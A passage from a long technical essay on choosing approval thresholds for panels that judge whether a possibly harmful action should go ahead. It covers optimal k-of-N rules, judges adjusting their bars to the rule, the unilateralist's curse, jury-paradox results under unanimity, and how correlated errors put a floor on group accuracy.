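The threshold rises by one for every two judges added, and in each of these panels it is one vote more than a majority. Sah and Stiglitz call this rate of increase the marginal majority rule and show that it is best whenever the judges' two error rates are equal, whatever the mix and value of the proposals. For any judges, they find that the best threshold rises as the committee grows, but by less than one approval per new member. Panels with an even number of members need a small adjustment. Six judges at κ = 20 should require four approvals, an ordinary majority, because a majority of six already has two more votes than the minority.

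The falling loss in the last column must be weighed against the cost of consulting more people. If 10% of proposals are harmful, going from five judges to nine reduces the expected loss per proposal by about a sixth of the benefit of one good action. Going from nine to 21 reduces it by only about another twentieth of that benefit and takes 12 more judges rather than four. Sah and Stiglitz prove that when each judge costs more, the best committee size and the best threshold both fall, and the committee size falls by more.

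### Two reasons to require more than a majority

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, derive a general form of the rule, in which each judge may have different error rates. In their formula, the quota has one term for the prior and costs and one for each judge. If the judges are all alike, it rearranges into three parts:

k = N/2 + (ln κ) / D + N × ln[ p_B(1 − p_B) / (p_G(1 − p_G)) ] / (2D), rounded up

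The formula starts from half the panel. The middle part adds votes when false go-aheads matter more than missed benefits. It does not depend on N, so in the running example at κ = 20 it adds 0.9 of a vote whether the panel has five members or 500. The last part adds votes when the judges approve too readily, and it grows in proportion to the size of the panel. If the two error rates are equal, p_B(1 − p_B) equals p_G(1 − p_G), so the logarithm is zero and the last part disappears.

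A judge may approve too readily for innocent reasons. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the example of a doctor whose diagnostic test finds a condition too often, so the doctor is good at identifying people who have it and poor at identifying those who do not. A safety reviewer whose checklist omits most of the serious hazards would also approve too readily.

If judges approve 95% of good actions and 40% of bad ones, each approval multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 2.4, while each rejection divides it by 12. One rejection cancels nearly three approvals, so about 74% of the votes must be approvals to balance the evidence. In a large group, about 74% is the best threshold even if κ is 1 and nobody thinks false go-aheads are worse than missed benefits.

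The table compares these lenient judges with the balanced judges of the running example.

| Judges | Balanced, κ = 20 | Lenient, κ = 1 | Lenient, κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 (80%) | 4 (80%) | 5 (100%) |
| 21 | 12 (57%) | 16 (76%) | 17 (81%) |
| 101 | 52 (51%) | 75 (74%) | 76 (75%) |

With five judges, a four-vote threshold may reflect either high stakes or lenient judges, and the threshold alone does not show which. The difference matters when the panel grows. Suppose an organisation has balanced judges and requires four approvals out of five because κ is 20. If it expands to 21 judges and keeps the 80% share, it will require 17 approvals and block 23% of good actions. Its loss will be 0.23, almost the same as with five judges. If it required 12 approvals instead, its loss would be 0.001.

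An organisation with lenient judges can make the opposite mistake of setting its threshold too low. If it requires 12 approvals from 21 judges on the principle that large panels need little more than a majority, it will approve 8.5% of bad actions. Requiring 16 approvals cuts this to less than 0.1% and still lets through more than 99.9% of good actions.

The reverse holds for judges who are too strict. If they approve only 60% of good actions and 5% of bad ones, the best share of approvals to require in a large panel is about 26%. Approval from a small minority is strong evidence that an action is good, because these judges rarely approve bad ones.

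Sah and Stiglitz combine the two reasons in one result. If κ is above 1 and judges approve bad actions more often than they reject good ones, the best threshold is at least half the committee. If κ is below 1 and judges reject good actions more often than they approve bad ones, the best threshold is no higher than a majority. When the two reasons conflict, the result gives no answer, and the organisation has to put its own numbers into the formula.

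In very large groups, only the judges' error rates matter. The share of judges who approve a bad action settles near p_B and the share who approve a good one settles near p_G, so requiring any fixed share of approvals between the two leads to the right decision almost every time, an observation Sah and Stiglitz credit to a referee. By contrast, Li and Hai prove that a growing group ends up accepting everything if it requires a fixed number of approvals, k, and rejecting everything if it requires unanimity.

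### Firms, bureaus and committees

The economic theory behind this calculation began with *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984), which compared two extremes, a one-of-two rule (a polyarchy of two firms) and a two-of-two rule (a hierarchy of two bureaus).

The two rules differ only if the judges disagree, which happens with probability 2p_G(1 − p_G) for a good action and 2p_B(1 − p_B) for a bad one. So one approval is better than two if

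p_G(1 − p_G) > κ × p_B(1 − p_B)

At κ = 1, this simplifies to p_G + p_B < 1, the condition in the 1984 paper. If judges approve 40% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, the one-approval rule is better up to κ = 2.7. Such judges reject most good projects, so a second chance at approval is valuable.

Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible than those that don't. That may be fair for ordinary investments, where a bad project loses roughly what a good one earns, but it would be a poor guide to actions that might be catastrophic. At κ = 20, judges who approve half of the good actions would have to approve fewer than 1.3% of the bad ones for a single approval to be enough. With the judges in the running example, requiring two approvals out of two is better than requiring one whenever κ exceeds 1.

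The 1984 paper also points out that the rule affects which projects people propose, because inventors have an incentive to develop projects that will be approved. A lenient rule may therefore attract worse proposals and raise the prior, and with it κ. In the running example, even if the share of harmful proposals doubled from 10% to 20%, κ would rise from 20 to 45 and four approvals would still be best. But a group whose κ is near the edge of a band, or whose judges are noisier, should estimate the prior under the rule it means to adopt.

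Some organisations cannot choose k at all, because everyone they consult has a veto. They can still choose how many people to consult. Sah and Stiglitz derive the best number of levels in a hierarchy, and without the cost of evaluation it is

n = ln(κ × ln p_B / ln p_G) / ln(p_G / p_B)

For the running example at κ = 20, the result is 3.2. Three vetoes give a loss of 0.48, compared with 0.80 for two, 0.51 for four and 0.58 for five. With ten vetoes, the loss is 0.82, because the group blocks most good actions. Sah and Stiglitz find that hierarchies should be shorter if the proposals are better or evaluation is more expensive. Adding an approver can make the system worse even if that person is as competent as the others.

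### Why nothing beats the best threshold

In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz suggest that a more complicated committee might do better than a simple one. For example, members could form two subcommittees, each with its own threshold, and a project would need approval from both. This would give the organisation more numbers to adjust, so Sah and Stiglitz find it puzzling that simple organisations are so common.

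Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), looked for the best rule for people who share a goal but may differ in ability, considering only rules that treat the two options alike. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan solved the general problem, with unequal priors, losses and error rates, in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997). Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich explain that, for independent judges, the best of all possible rules is a weighted vote with a quota. If the judges are also equally able, their weights are equal and the rule is a k-of-N rule.

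This covers every rule that turns a set of votes into a decision, including rules with subcommittees, chairs and casting votes. Suppose six judges from the running example, at κ = 20, sit in two panels of three, and an action needs a majority in both. The loss is 0.22, compared with 0.20 if all six vote together and four approvals are enough. Both designs need at least four approvals, but the two-panel design rejects an action with exactly four if three come from the same panel. That is a mistake, because four approvals and two rejections are the same evidence wherever the judges sit, and at 28 to 1 that evidence is strong enough to act on.

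Panels can still be useful. One panel may have expertise that another lacks, or may look at different evidence, and then their votes should not count equally. A sequence of panels may also save work, as a hierarchy does. The theorem shows only that dividing interchangeable judges into panels does not by itself improve the decision.

### When majority voting fails although the judges are usually right

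Majority voting can fail even if each judge is usually right, as the earlier example of judges with bars of −1.5 showed. Marshall and colleagues' *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* maps out when this happens and proposes fixing it with a quorum, or share of approvals needed, that lies between p_B and p_G.

They let each decision-maker choose the bar that would be best if that person acted alone. The table below gives three of their scenarios, restated in terms of good and bad actions. The approval rates follow from their signal model, in which good and bad cases are one noise unit apart, compared with two in the running example.

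| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good actions | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Cost of a false go-ahead (missed benefit = 1) | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| κ | 0.44 | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| p_G | 90.5% | 91.1% | 17.0% |
| p_B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 2.5% |
| One judge is right | 85.2% | 74.7% | 41.1% |
| A very large majority is right | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Quorum they used instead | 70% | 75% | 3.5% |

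In scenario A, each judge is right 85% of the time but approves 62% of bad actions. As the group grows, the majority therefore approves nearly everything and is right only 90% of the time, which is the share of actions that are good. A reader of Condorcet would expect it to be right almost always, given the judges' individual accuracy. In scenario B the same thing happens, and the large majority is worse than one judge. With quorums of 70% and 75%, large groups become almost perfectly accurate in both scenarios.

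In Scenario C, by contrast, the judges are right less than half the time, so Condorcet's theorem predicts that a large majority will nearly always be wrong. Such a majority actually rejects every action, so it is right about the 30% that are bad. Because approving a bad action is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the judges set a strict bar and are often wrong because they reject most good actions. Since they almost never approve a bad action, a few approvals are strong evidence that an action is good, and a very low quorum works.

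The quorums in the table may not be the best ones, because Marshall and colleagues place each quorum within the interval without optimising it. In scenario C, the formula puts the best quorum for a large group at about 8%. The difference matters for groups of realistic size. With 100 judges, a 3.5% quorum means four approvals and lets through 25% of bad actions, which is slightly worse than never acting at κ = 4.3. Requiring nine approvals lets through 0.1% of bad actions and blocks 0.8% of good ones.

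Marshall and colleagues conclude that majority voting is usually suboptimal, though how often depends on how hard the cases are. In their model, when judges set their own best bars, a majority approaches perfect accuracy as the group grows only if κ is between 0.61 and 1.65. For judges as accurate as those in the running example, the range is 0.14 to 7.4. Even inside that range, a majority may not be the best threshold for a small group.

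Their advice and the formula for k are both correct, although they recommend a quorum below one half if false go-aheads are relatively harmful, while the formula requires more approvals as κ rises. The two hold different things constant. Li and Hai prove that a higher κ never lowers the best threshold for judges with given approval rates. But if every judge responds to a higher κ by requiring stronger evidence before approving, each approval becomes stronger evidence, and the group needs fewer of them.

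In the running example, a judge deciding alone at κ = 20 does best with a bar of about 1.5. If all five judges use that bar, each approves 30.9% of good actions and 0.6% of bad ones, and the best threshold falls from four approvals to two. The loss is then 0.52, more than twice the 0.24 that the group achieves with bars of 0 and a threshold of four. If the judges raise their bars and the group still requires four approvals, it counts the harm of a catastrophe twice, in the bars and in the threshold, and blocks about 97% of good actions.

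## Judges who adjust to the rule

People respond to the rules they work under, but the calculation so far has held each judge's personal bar fixed while the organisation chose k. Reviewers are likely to hesitate longer over releasing a dangerous technique if they know a single approval is enough than if they know four colleagues must also agree. The bar and the threshold control the same trade-off, so an organisation that sets the threshold without knowing the bar may end up far from the best combination of the two.

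### The best bar for each rule

Suppose the five judges of the running example agree on a common bar that minimises the group's loss at κ = 20. In this example an estimate of x is e²ˣ times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad, so each bar corresponds to a strength of evidence. With a bar of 0, a judge approves whenever the evidence favours "good" at all, while with a bar of 1 the evidence must favour "good" by about 7 to 1.

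| Approvals needed, out of five | Loss with bars at 0 | Best common bar | Evidence that bar demands | Loss with the best bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.57 | 1.90 | 45 to 1 for | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3.62 | 0.99 | 7 to 1 for | 0.29 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.65 | 0.43 | 2.4 to 1 for | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.24 | −0.05 | about even | 0.23 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.58 | −0.57 | no worse than 3 to 1 against | 0.34 |

Caution prevents most of the damage that lone actors do. With each judge's bar at 1.90, the one-of-five rule has a lower loss than never acting (1) or letting one judge decide alone with the best bar for that situation (0.82). Its loss is still two and a half times that of a majority. Each judge approves so few actions, good or bad, that the group misses 36% of the good ones, compared with 14% for a majority using its own best bar. However strict the judges are, the outcome still depends on the highest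 estimate instead of the median.

The table also shows that the group gains little from adjusting its bars if the threshold already suits them. Requiring four approvals with bars at 0 gives a loss of 0.24, and no combination of rule and common bar gives a loss below 0.22.

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high each person's estimate of an initiative's value should be before they go ahead, when any one of them can act alone. In their model, the true value is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor should go ahead on any estimate above 0. The best bar rises to 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four.

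An actor whose estimate is exactly 0.54, the bar for two actors, should expect the initiative to be worth 0.27 on that evidence alone, because in this model about half of any estimate is noise. But this actor's decision changes the outcome only if the other actor holds back, which means the other estimate was below 0.54. Taking that into account lowers the expected value to zero. Bidders in auctions can avoid the winner's curse in the same way, by offering what the object would be worth if theirs turned out to be the highest bid, which economists call bid shading.

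Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can adjust this way in practice. The actors would have to know the prior and the amount of noise, and know that their errors are independent and that everyone else is following the same strategy. People have limited ability to calculate, and the value of a real initiative is seldom a number that different actors could compare.

Relying on every actor to be cautious is also fragile. If four of the five lone actors in the running example use a bar of 1.90 and the fifth keeps a bar of 0, the loss rises from 0.55 to 3.4, because the fifth actor alone carries out 16% of bad actions. Under majority rule, with four judges at 0.43 and one at 0, the loss rises only from 0.22 to 0.24.

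### Choosing the size, the rule and the bar together

In *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations* (2004), the economist Winston Koh studies an organisation that chooses all three at once. He assumes only that a higher estimate is always stronger evidence that a project is good. For a panel of a given size, the best bar falls as the rule requires more approvals, which the table also shows. For a given number of approvals, the best bar rises as the panel grows. In the running example, the best bar under a one-approval rule is 1.50 for a single judge and 1.90 for five.

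Koh then argues that if the panel's size and approval rule can both vary, the best bar for each judge depends only on the judges' expertise. The prior and the costs affect only how many judges to consult and how many approvals to require. An organisation could therefore set the bar before choosing the rule. Koh also concludes that small panels can do as well as large ones. If each extra judge costs something, the best design would be unanimity when κ is above 1 and a one-of-N rule when it is below 1.

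These last conclusions do not hold in the running example. At κ = 20, one judge using the best bar has a loss of 0.82, and five judges can reduce it to 0.22. With three judges and the best bar for each rule, requiring two approvals gives a loss of 0.44 and requiring unanimity gives 0.48.

Koh's conditions test one change at a time, so a design can meet all of them and still not be the best. With five judges, four required approvals and a bar of −0.05, changing only the bar or only the number of approvals makes the design worse. So does adding or removing one judge while still requiring four approvals. This design meets all of Koh's conditions, yet adding two judges and raising the threshold to five approvals, with the same bar, cuts the loss from 0.23 to 0.12.

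The same difficulty affects any organisation that tunes its procedure step by step. In each row of the table above, the judges use the best bar for their rule, and no other threshold would do better with that bar. A group of lone actors who have learned to demand evidence of 45 to 1 would find that requiring a second approval made things worse if they kept the same bar. Moving to a majority helps only if the judges lower their bars at the same time, so an organisation should compare whole rows rather than single changes.

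The useful part of Koh's argument is the suggestion to keep each judge's bar where votes are most informative and set the threshold to account for the prior and the costs. The earlier calculations used this approach, with a bar of about 0 for the balanced judges in the running example.

### What a decisive vote implies

The best bars follow from a question that a judge can ask before voting: in what circumstances would this vote change the outcome? Under a k-of-N rule it does so only if exactly k − 1 of the other judges approve. That split is itself evidence about the action, and a judge who wants the best outcome should vote as if it had occurred. Game theorists call such a vote pivotal. Rhim and Goyal (2012), in *Keep Ballots Secret*, derive the best common bar from this event. At the bar, an estimate should be just strong enough that

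evidence for "good" at the bar = κ × (p_B / p_G)ᵏ⁻¹ × [(1 − p_B) / (1 − p_G)]ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The approval rates p_G and p_B depend on the bar, so the equation has to be solved by trial and error. Under unanimity, the last factor disappears and the other four judges' approvals lower the evidence a judge needs, while under the one-of-N rule, the middle factor disappears and the other four judges' rejections raise the evidence needed.

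The formula also gives the fifth judge's best bar when the other four keep theirs at 0. At κ = 20, that bar is 4.8 if one approval is enough, 1.5 under majority rule, −0.17 if four approvals are needed and −1.8 under unanimity. Requiring four approvals is the best rule for judges with bars at 0, and it gives a strategic judge almost no reason to change.

This is true more generally if each judge has only a favourable or an unfavourable report, not a graded estimate. The best threshold is the smallest number of favourable reports that justifies acting. A pivotal judge's favourable report brings the total up to that number, so the judge should approve, while an unfavourable report leaves the total one short, so the judge should reject. Each judge therefore does best by voting honestly, as long as the others do too. Strategic voting becomes a problem when the threshold is wrong for the evidence.

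### Why unanimity can let through more bad actions

Juries are the best-known example of judges adjusting to the rule. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that when jurors vote strategically, requiring a unanimous verdict can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. Many people assume instead that unanimity protects the innocent but acquits more of the guilty.

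Suppose there are five judges whose reports are right 75% of the time, good and bad actions are equally common, and both errors matter equally, so κ = 1. Under unanimity, a judge with an unfavourable report can change the outcome only if the other four approve. If those four vote honestly, their reports are all favourable, and four favourable reports against one unfavourable report make the action 27 times as likely to be good as bad. The judge should therefore approve despite the unfavourable report.

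But if every judge reasons this way, they all always approve, and their approvals carry no information. A judge who expected that would go back to relying on the report. If judges with an unfavourable report approve 57% of the time, they are indifferent between approving and rejecting, so no judge gains by changing.

Lone actors face the opposite problem. An actor with a favourable report can change the outcome only if the other four hold back. If the others follow their reports, all four must have unfavourable ones, so the actor should hold back too. But if favourable reports never led anyone to act, the actor would learn nothing from the others' inaction and should go ahead. With five actors, these considerations balance when each actor with a favourable report acts 43% of the time. With 15 actors, the figure is 15%.

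| Rule and behaviour | Five judges: bad action goes ahead | Five judges: good action blocked | Very large group: bad action goes ahead | Very large group: good action blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval, honest | 76.3% | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| One approval, strategic | 43.3% | 14.4% | 42.3% | 19.2% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Unanimity, strategic | 14.4% | 43.3% | 19.2% | 42.3% |
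| Unanimity, honest | 0.1% | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |

Strategic judges under unanimity approve 14.4% of bad actions, compared with 10.4% under a simple majority. The unanimity rate rises with the number of judges, from 10.8% for three judges towards 19.2% in very large groups. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the failure of this error rate to fall to zero. Lone actors who reason strategically avoid the near-certain disaster of the unilateralist's curse, but they still carry out about 42% of bad actions, however many of them there are.

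In a large group, each actor goes ahead so rarely that on average 0.55 people act when the action is bad and 1.65 when it is good. These averages stay the same as the group grows, so the errors persist. Majority voting uses everyone's report and does not have this limit. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that many rules, including a simple majority, have much lower rates of both errors than unanimity.

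Strategic voting can help the group by partly making up for a bad rule. Under unanimity, the loss at κ = 1, which is the sum of the two error rates, is 76.4% if judges vote honestly and 57.7% if they vote strategically. In 1998 the economist Andrew McLennan showed more generally that when the members of a group share the same aims, the best single strategy for all of them to use is also an equilibrium, meaning that no member could improve the result by departing from it. If one member could, then all of them moving slightly in that direction would also improve the result, and the original strategy would not have been the best.

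The theorem does not imply that every equilibrium is good, or that the best common strategy beats one in which people have different roles. In the example with five lone actors, naming one of them to decide alone gives a loss of 50%, against 57.7% when all five act strategically. In the running example, five cautious actors do better than one, with a loss of 0.55 against 0.82. The results differ because judges with graded estimates can reserve action for very strong evidence, while judges who have just a favourable or unfavourable report can hold back only by ignoring some of their favourable reports.

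The size of the paradox also depends on κ. At κ = 20, with the same 75% reports, a judge on a panel of five who has an unfavourable report should approve only about 3% of the time under unanimity. In very large groups, unanimity then lets through 0.2% of bad actions and blocks 87% of good ones. For an action that might be catastrophic, the main objection to unanimity is therefore that it blocks good actions. If judges have graded estimates, as in the running example, both errors eventually fall towards zero as a unanimous panel grows, but slowly. With 21 judges at κ = 20, the loss is 0.12 under unanimity with the best common bar, and 0.001 if 12 approvals are enough and bars stay at 0.

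*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, a reply by Coughlan, adds two features of real juries. A split jury leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal, and jurors can communicate before they vote. With either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under general conditions, and unanimity then does better than any other rule.

Suppose five judges each receive a report that is right 75% of the time. The group acts if all five approve and drops the action if all five reject. Any other result is a mistrial, and the case goes to five new judges. A judge with an unfavourable report can then reject a probably good action without blocking it, because a split vote only leads to another review. If the burden of extra reviews is small compared with the stakes, judges do best to vote according to their reports, and the final decision is wrong only 0.4% of the time.

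Much of this accuracy comes from using more judges, since a decision takes 4.2 panels on average, or 21 judges. A single majority vote among 21 judges would be wrong 0.6% of the time. An organisation that wants unanimity for its most dangerous decisions can still apply Coughlan's argument by treating one objection as a reason for a fresh review rather than a final veto.

### Voting one at a time

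Organisations often consult judges one at a time. Koh (2005), in *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, works out when they should stop if each review has a cost and the judges' approval rates are fixed. After each review, the organisation compares the number of approvals with two limits. It accepts the project if the number is above the upper limit, rejects it if the number is below the lower one, and otherwise asks another judge. The gap between the limits narrows as reviews become more expensive. Koh finds that unanimity and the one-of-N rule are best only in special circumstances, and that small changes in the prior, the costs or the judges' skill make them inferior.

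Consulting judges in sequence saves effort at other thresholds as well as in a hierarchy. If an action needs four approvals from the five judges in the running example, the organisation can stop after the second rejection. On average, it will consult 2.4 judges for a bad action and 4.3 for a good one.

Rhim and Goyal prove that, in their model, seeing earlier votes makes no difference to how later judges should vote, even though each vote carries information. Suppose five judges decide by majority at κ = 20 with their best bar of 0.43, and the first judge rejects the action. The rejection is evidence that the action is harmful and raises κ for the remaining judges from 20 to 65, which is a reason for them to be stricter. But the group now needs three approvals from four judges instead of three from five, which is a reason for them to be more lenient. These effects cancel exactly, so the best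 bar is still 0.43. If the first judge approves, κ falls to 2.1 and the rule becomes two approvals out of four, and the best bar is again 0.43.

The proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent, that they agree on how bad each error is, and that the first judge votes as if later judges could not see the vote. It also assumes that the best bar is the same for every judge, which Rhim and Goyal checked numerically for up to seven judges in several cases. Under these assumptions, the proof supports secret ballots, because judges who handled earlier votes perfectly would gain nothing from seeing them, and judges who took in the opinion behind those votes but forgot how they changed the rule would follow the first few voters too closely.

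### What people do in experiments

Laboratory evidence partly agrees with the theory about which rule to use and how people respond to it. *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, by the psychologists Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998), tested groups of five and seven people. Each member looked at a noisy display and voted yes or no on whether it contained a signal, and a fixed rule turned the votes into a group decision. The groups did best under a simple majority and worse as the rule became stricter, up to unanimity. Mathematically ideal groups showed the same pattern.

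Only some members lowered their bars when the rule became stricter, as the theory recommends. In the running example, where both errors count equally, the loss with bars at 0 is 0.06 for three approvals out of five, 0.18 for four and 0.58 for five. If every judge moves to the best bar for the rule, the loss falls to 0.07 for four approvals and 0.13 for five. Adjustment closes most of the gap in this example, but the stricter rules still have higher losses.

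The experiment supports a majority for tasks where the two errors are about equally bad. It does not directly support a majority at κ = 20. In the calculation for that case, four approvals work best if judges keep their bars at 0, and three and four work almost equally well if judges adjust their bars.

People may also change how carefully they judge. In *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, Hays (1995) had eight people look at displays of nine gauges and say which of two sources had produced the readings. They worked alone and then in groups of two, four, six and seven, which discussed each display before one member answered for the group. Larger groups were more accurate, but they fell further short of what a statistically ideal group could have achieved with the same information. Groups of two came fairly close to that ideal. Sorkin, Hays and West later used this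 study as the first experiment in a paper.

Hays considers several explanations, including poor coordination and social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the task. The study's design does not show which one was responsible, and discussion groups may lose information in ways that secret ballots do not. But a small drop in effort could cancel most of the benefit of a larger panel. If the noise rose from 1 to 1.3 when the panel in the running example grew from five judges to nine, the loss would be 0.22 instead of 0.06, which is barely better than with five judges. An organisation that enlarges a panel should therefore measure its judges' approval rates again.

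Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested strategic voting in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Groups of three or six people, each with private information, made a jury-like decision under either majority rule or unanimity. Some groups could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. This is roughly what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. For example, when each person's information is right 75% of the time, they predict that people whose information points to innocence will vote to convict 30% of the time in groups of three and 64% of the time in groups of six.

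The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well than the individual votes did. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the paradox. This may be because people adjust, but by less than the theory requires. In a group of six whose members each have information that is right 75% of the time, full adjustment leads a unanimous group to approve 15% of bad actions, compared with 4% for a majority of four. If people with unfavourable information approve 40% of the time, instead of the 64% that full adjustment requires, the unanimous group approves 3%.

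A false go-ahead happens under unanimity only if every judge makes a mistake, so its probability depends heavily on how much judges adjust their votes to the rule. An organisation cannot assume that its judges will ignore the rule, or that they will respond to it as a game theorist would.

### Correcting for the stakes twice

The earlier example of judges with bars of 1.5 showed the danger of counting a catastrophe's harm twice, once in the threshold and again in the votes. The next table gives the loss at κ = 20 for five judges who use one of three bars. A judge with a bar of 0 ignores the prior and the costs, 0.43 is the best bar under majority rule, and 1.5 is the best bar for a judge deciding alone.

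| Personal bar | 2 approvals | 3 approvals | 4 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.62 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 0.43 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

A threshold of four is nearly ideal for judges with a bar of 0, but hardly better than never acting for judges who each vote as if the whole decision were theirs. Conscientious experts may well vote this way, especially if someone has just told them how terrible a mistake would be. A threshold can also be too low. If a panel requires only two approvals because its members are known to be strict, and new members join who vote on a plain reading of the evidence, the loss can rise from 0.52 to as much as 3.62.

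To avoid correcting twice for the prior and the costs, the organisation can decide whether the threshold or the judges should account for them, and tell the judges. If the threshold accounts for them, as in the earlier calculations, the organisation should ask judges whether the evidence fits a good action better than a harmful one. It should tell them to set aside how common harmful proposals are and how bad the harm would be, because the number of approvals required already allows for both. It should also ask them not to guess how others will vote. Judges are more likely to accept these instructions if they know that an honest vote is very nearly the best vote under a well-chosen threshold.

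This instruction will not suit every panel. Some professionals have a duty to weigh the consequences themselves, and others will do so whatever their instructions are. The organisation can then accept their strict bars for approval and lower the threshold to match.

The organisation needs to know which bar its judges are really using. The test on past cases can show this, especially if the organisation mixes those cases, unmarked, into ordinary work. A judge with a bar of 0 should approve about 17 out of 20 good actions, and a judge with a bar of 1.5 about six, so even a short test can tell them apart. The organisation has to run the test under the rule it intends to use, because changing the threshold may move the bars again.

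## When judges share their mistakes

The formula for the best threshold assumes that judges err independently, but judges often make the same mistakes for the same reasons. Dietrich and Spiekermann list three kinds of common cause. Judges may share evidence, or a perspective that comes from a common language, method or hypothesis. They may also share circumstances unrelated to the question, such as noise or heat, that affect everyone's judgment. A secret ballot stops judges from influencing each other's votes, but it removes none of these causes.

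### One shared error and many private ones

Li and Hai describe this with a one-factor model, in which each judge's error has a shared part and a private part. The shared part is the same for every judge who looks at a given action, and it changes from one action to the next. The private parts are independent. For the running example, this can be written as

judge i's error = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ

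where W is the shared part, eᵢ is the private part, and all of them are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. At ρ = 0 the judges err independently, and at ρ = 1 they are copies of one another. Each judge's total noise is 1 whatever the value of ρ, so a single judge still approves 84.1% of good actions and 15.9% of bad ones.

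Votes are less correlated than the errors behind them, because a vote records only whether an estimate fell above or below the bar. When the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.5, two given judges both approve 6.3% of bad actions, compared with 2.5% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their votes is only 0.28. Many studies report the correlation between votes, so their figures need converting before they go into this model.

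Now suppose N judges assess an action worth −1 and someone averages their estimates. The average is

−1 + √ρ × W + the average of the private parts

The last term has a standard deviation of √((1 − ρ)/N), which shrinks as the number of judges grows. At ρ = 0.5, it is 0.32 for five judges and 0.07 for a hundred, while the shared term's standard deviation is 0.71 however many judges there are.

### The error that more judges cannot remove

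In a very large group, the private errors cancel and the median estimate of a bad action settles at −1 + √ρ × W. A majority then approves the action whenever W is greater than 1/√ρ. More generally, if each judge decides correctly with probability p, the chance that an endless majority is wrong is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For the judges in the running example, p is 0.841 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 1. One judge errs 15.9% of the time. At ρ = 0.5, five judges deciding by majority err 10.6% of the time, and the formula gives a lower limit of Φ(−1.41), or 7.9%, however many judges are added. At ρ = 0.25 the limit is 2.3%. Li and Hai take the formula from credit risk, where it describes loans that tend to default together.

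Changing the threshold doesn't remove the floor on the loss either. At κ = 20 and ρ = 0.5, a panel with unlimited judges has a loss of 0.50 at its best threshold, about twice the 0.24 that five independent judges achieve. Li and Hai prove that when errors are correlated on both good and bad actions, every rule that uses only the votes has a positive floor.

Shared errors also raise the best threshold for a very large panel. With balanced judges and κ = 20, it is barely more than 50% approval if errors are independent, but about 86% at ρ = 0.5. Polling thousands of judges reveals their common estimate almost exactly, but that estimate may be wrong. Acting is justified only if the estimate is above about 0.75, and at that level about 86% of the judges approve.

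### How each rule changes

The next table gives the false go-ahead rates for five judges at three levels of shared error. As before, the missed benefit rates are the same numbers in reverse order.

| Approvals needed, out of five | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 49.5% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| 3 (majority) | 3.1% | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 4.7% |
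| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Requiring unanimous approval gives much less protection when judges share their mistakes. Five independent judges all approve a bad action about once in 10,000 cases, but five judges whose errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5 do so about once in 67. Each extra veto multiplies the protection when judges are independent, but adds less when their errors are correlated, because the judge who would have objected has often made the same mistake as the others.

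Under the one-of-five rule, by contrast, the false go-ahead rate falls from 57.8% to 41.4%, because the most optimistic of five similar estimates is less extreme than the most optimistic of five independent ones. This softens the unilateralist's curse. If the twenty nations that could each cool the planet relied on similar climate models, ρ might be 0.5, and the chance that at least one sprays would fall from 96.8% to about 65%. But Li and Hai show that for any ρ below 1, the chance that someone acts still rises towards certainty as more actors join. Correlation also makes one-of-N rules worse at letting good actions through. Under one-of-five, good actions are blocked 1.5% of the time instead of 0.01%.

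Shared error can therefore change which threshold is best.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Loss at κ = 20, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (majority) | 0.65 | 1.50 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

An organisation that assumes its judges err independently will require four approvals. If ρ is really 0.5, it will let through 17 times as many bad actions as it expects and do worse than if it never acted. Requiring all five approvals is better.

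Votes that share errors carry less evidence, so the prior and the costs count for more. At ρ = 0.5, four approvals are best only for κ between 1.8 and 6.3, and five for κ between 6.3 and 39. Above 39, it is best never to act. With independent errors, five approvals were best for κ between 149 and about 4,190. If κ is well below 1, shared errors lower the best threshold. At κ = 0.05, it falls from two approvals to one.

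### When a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than a split one

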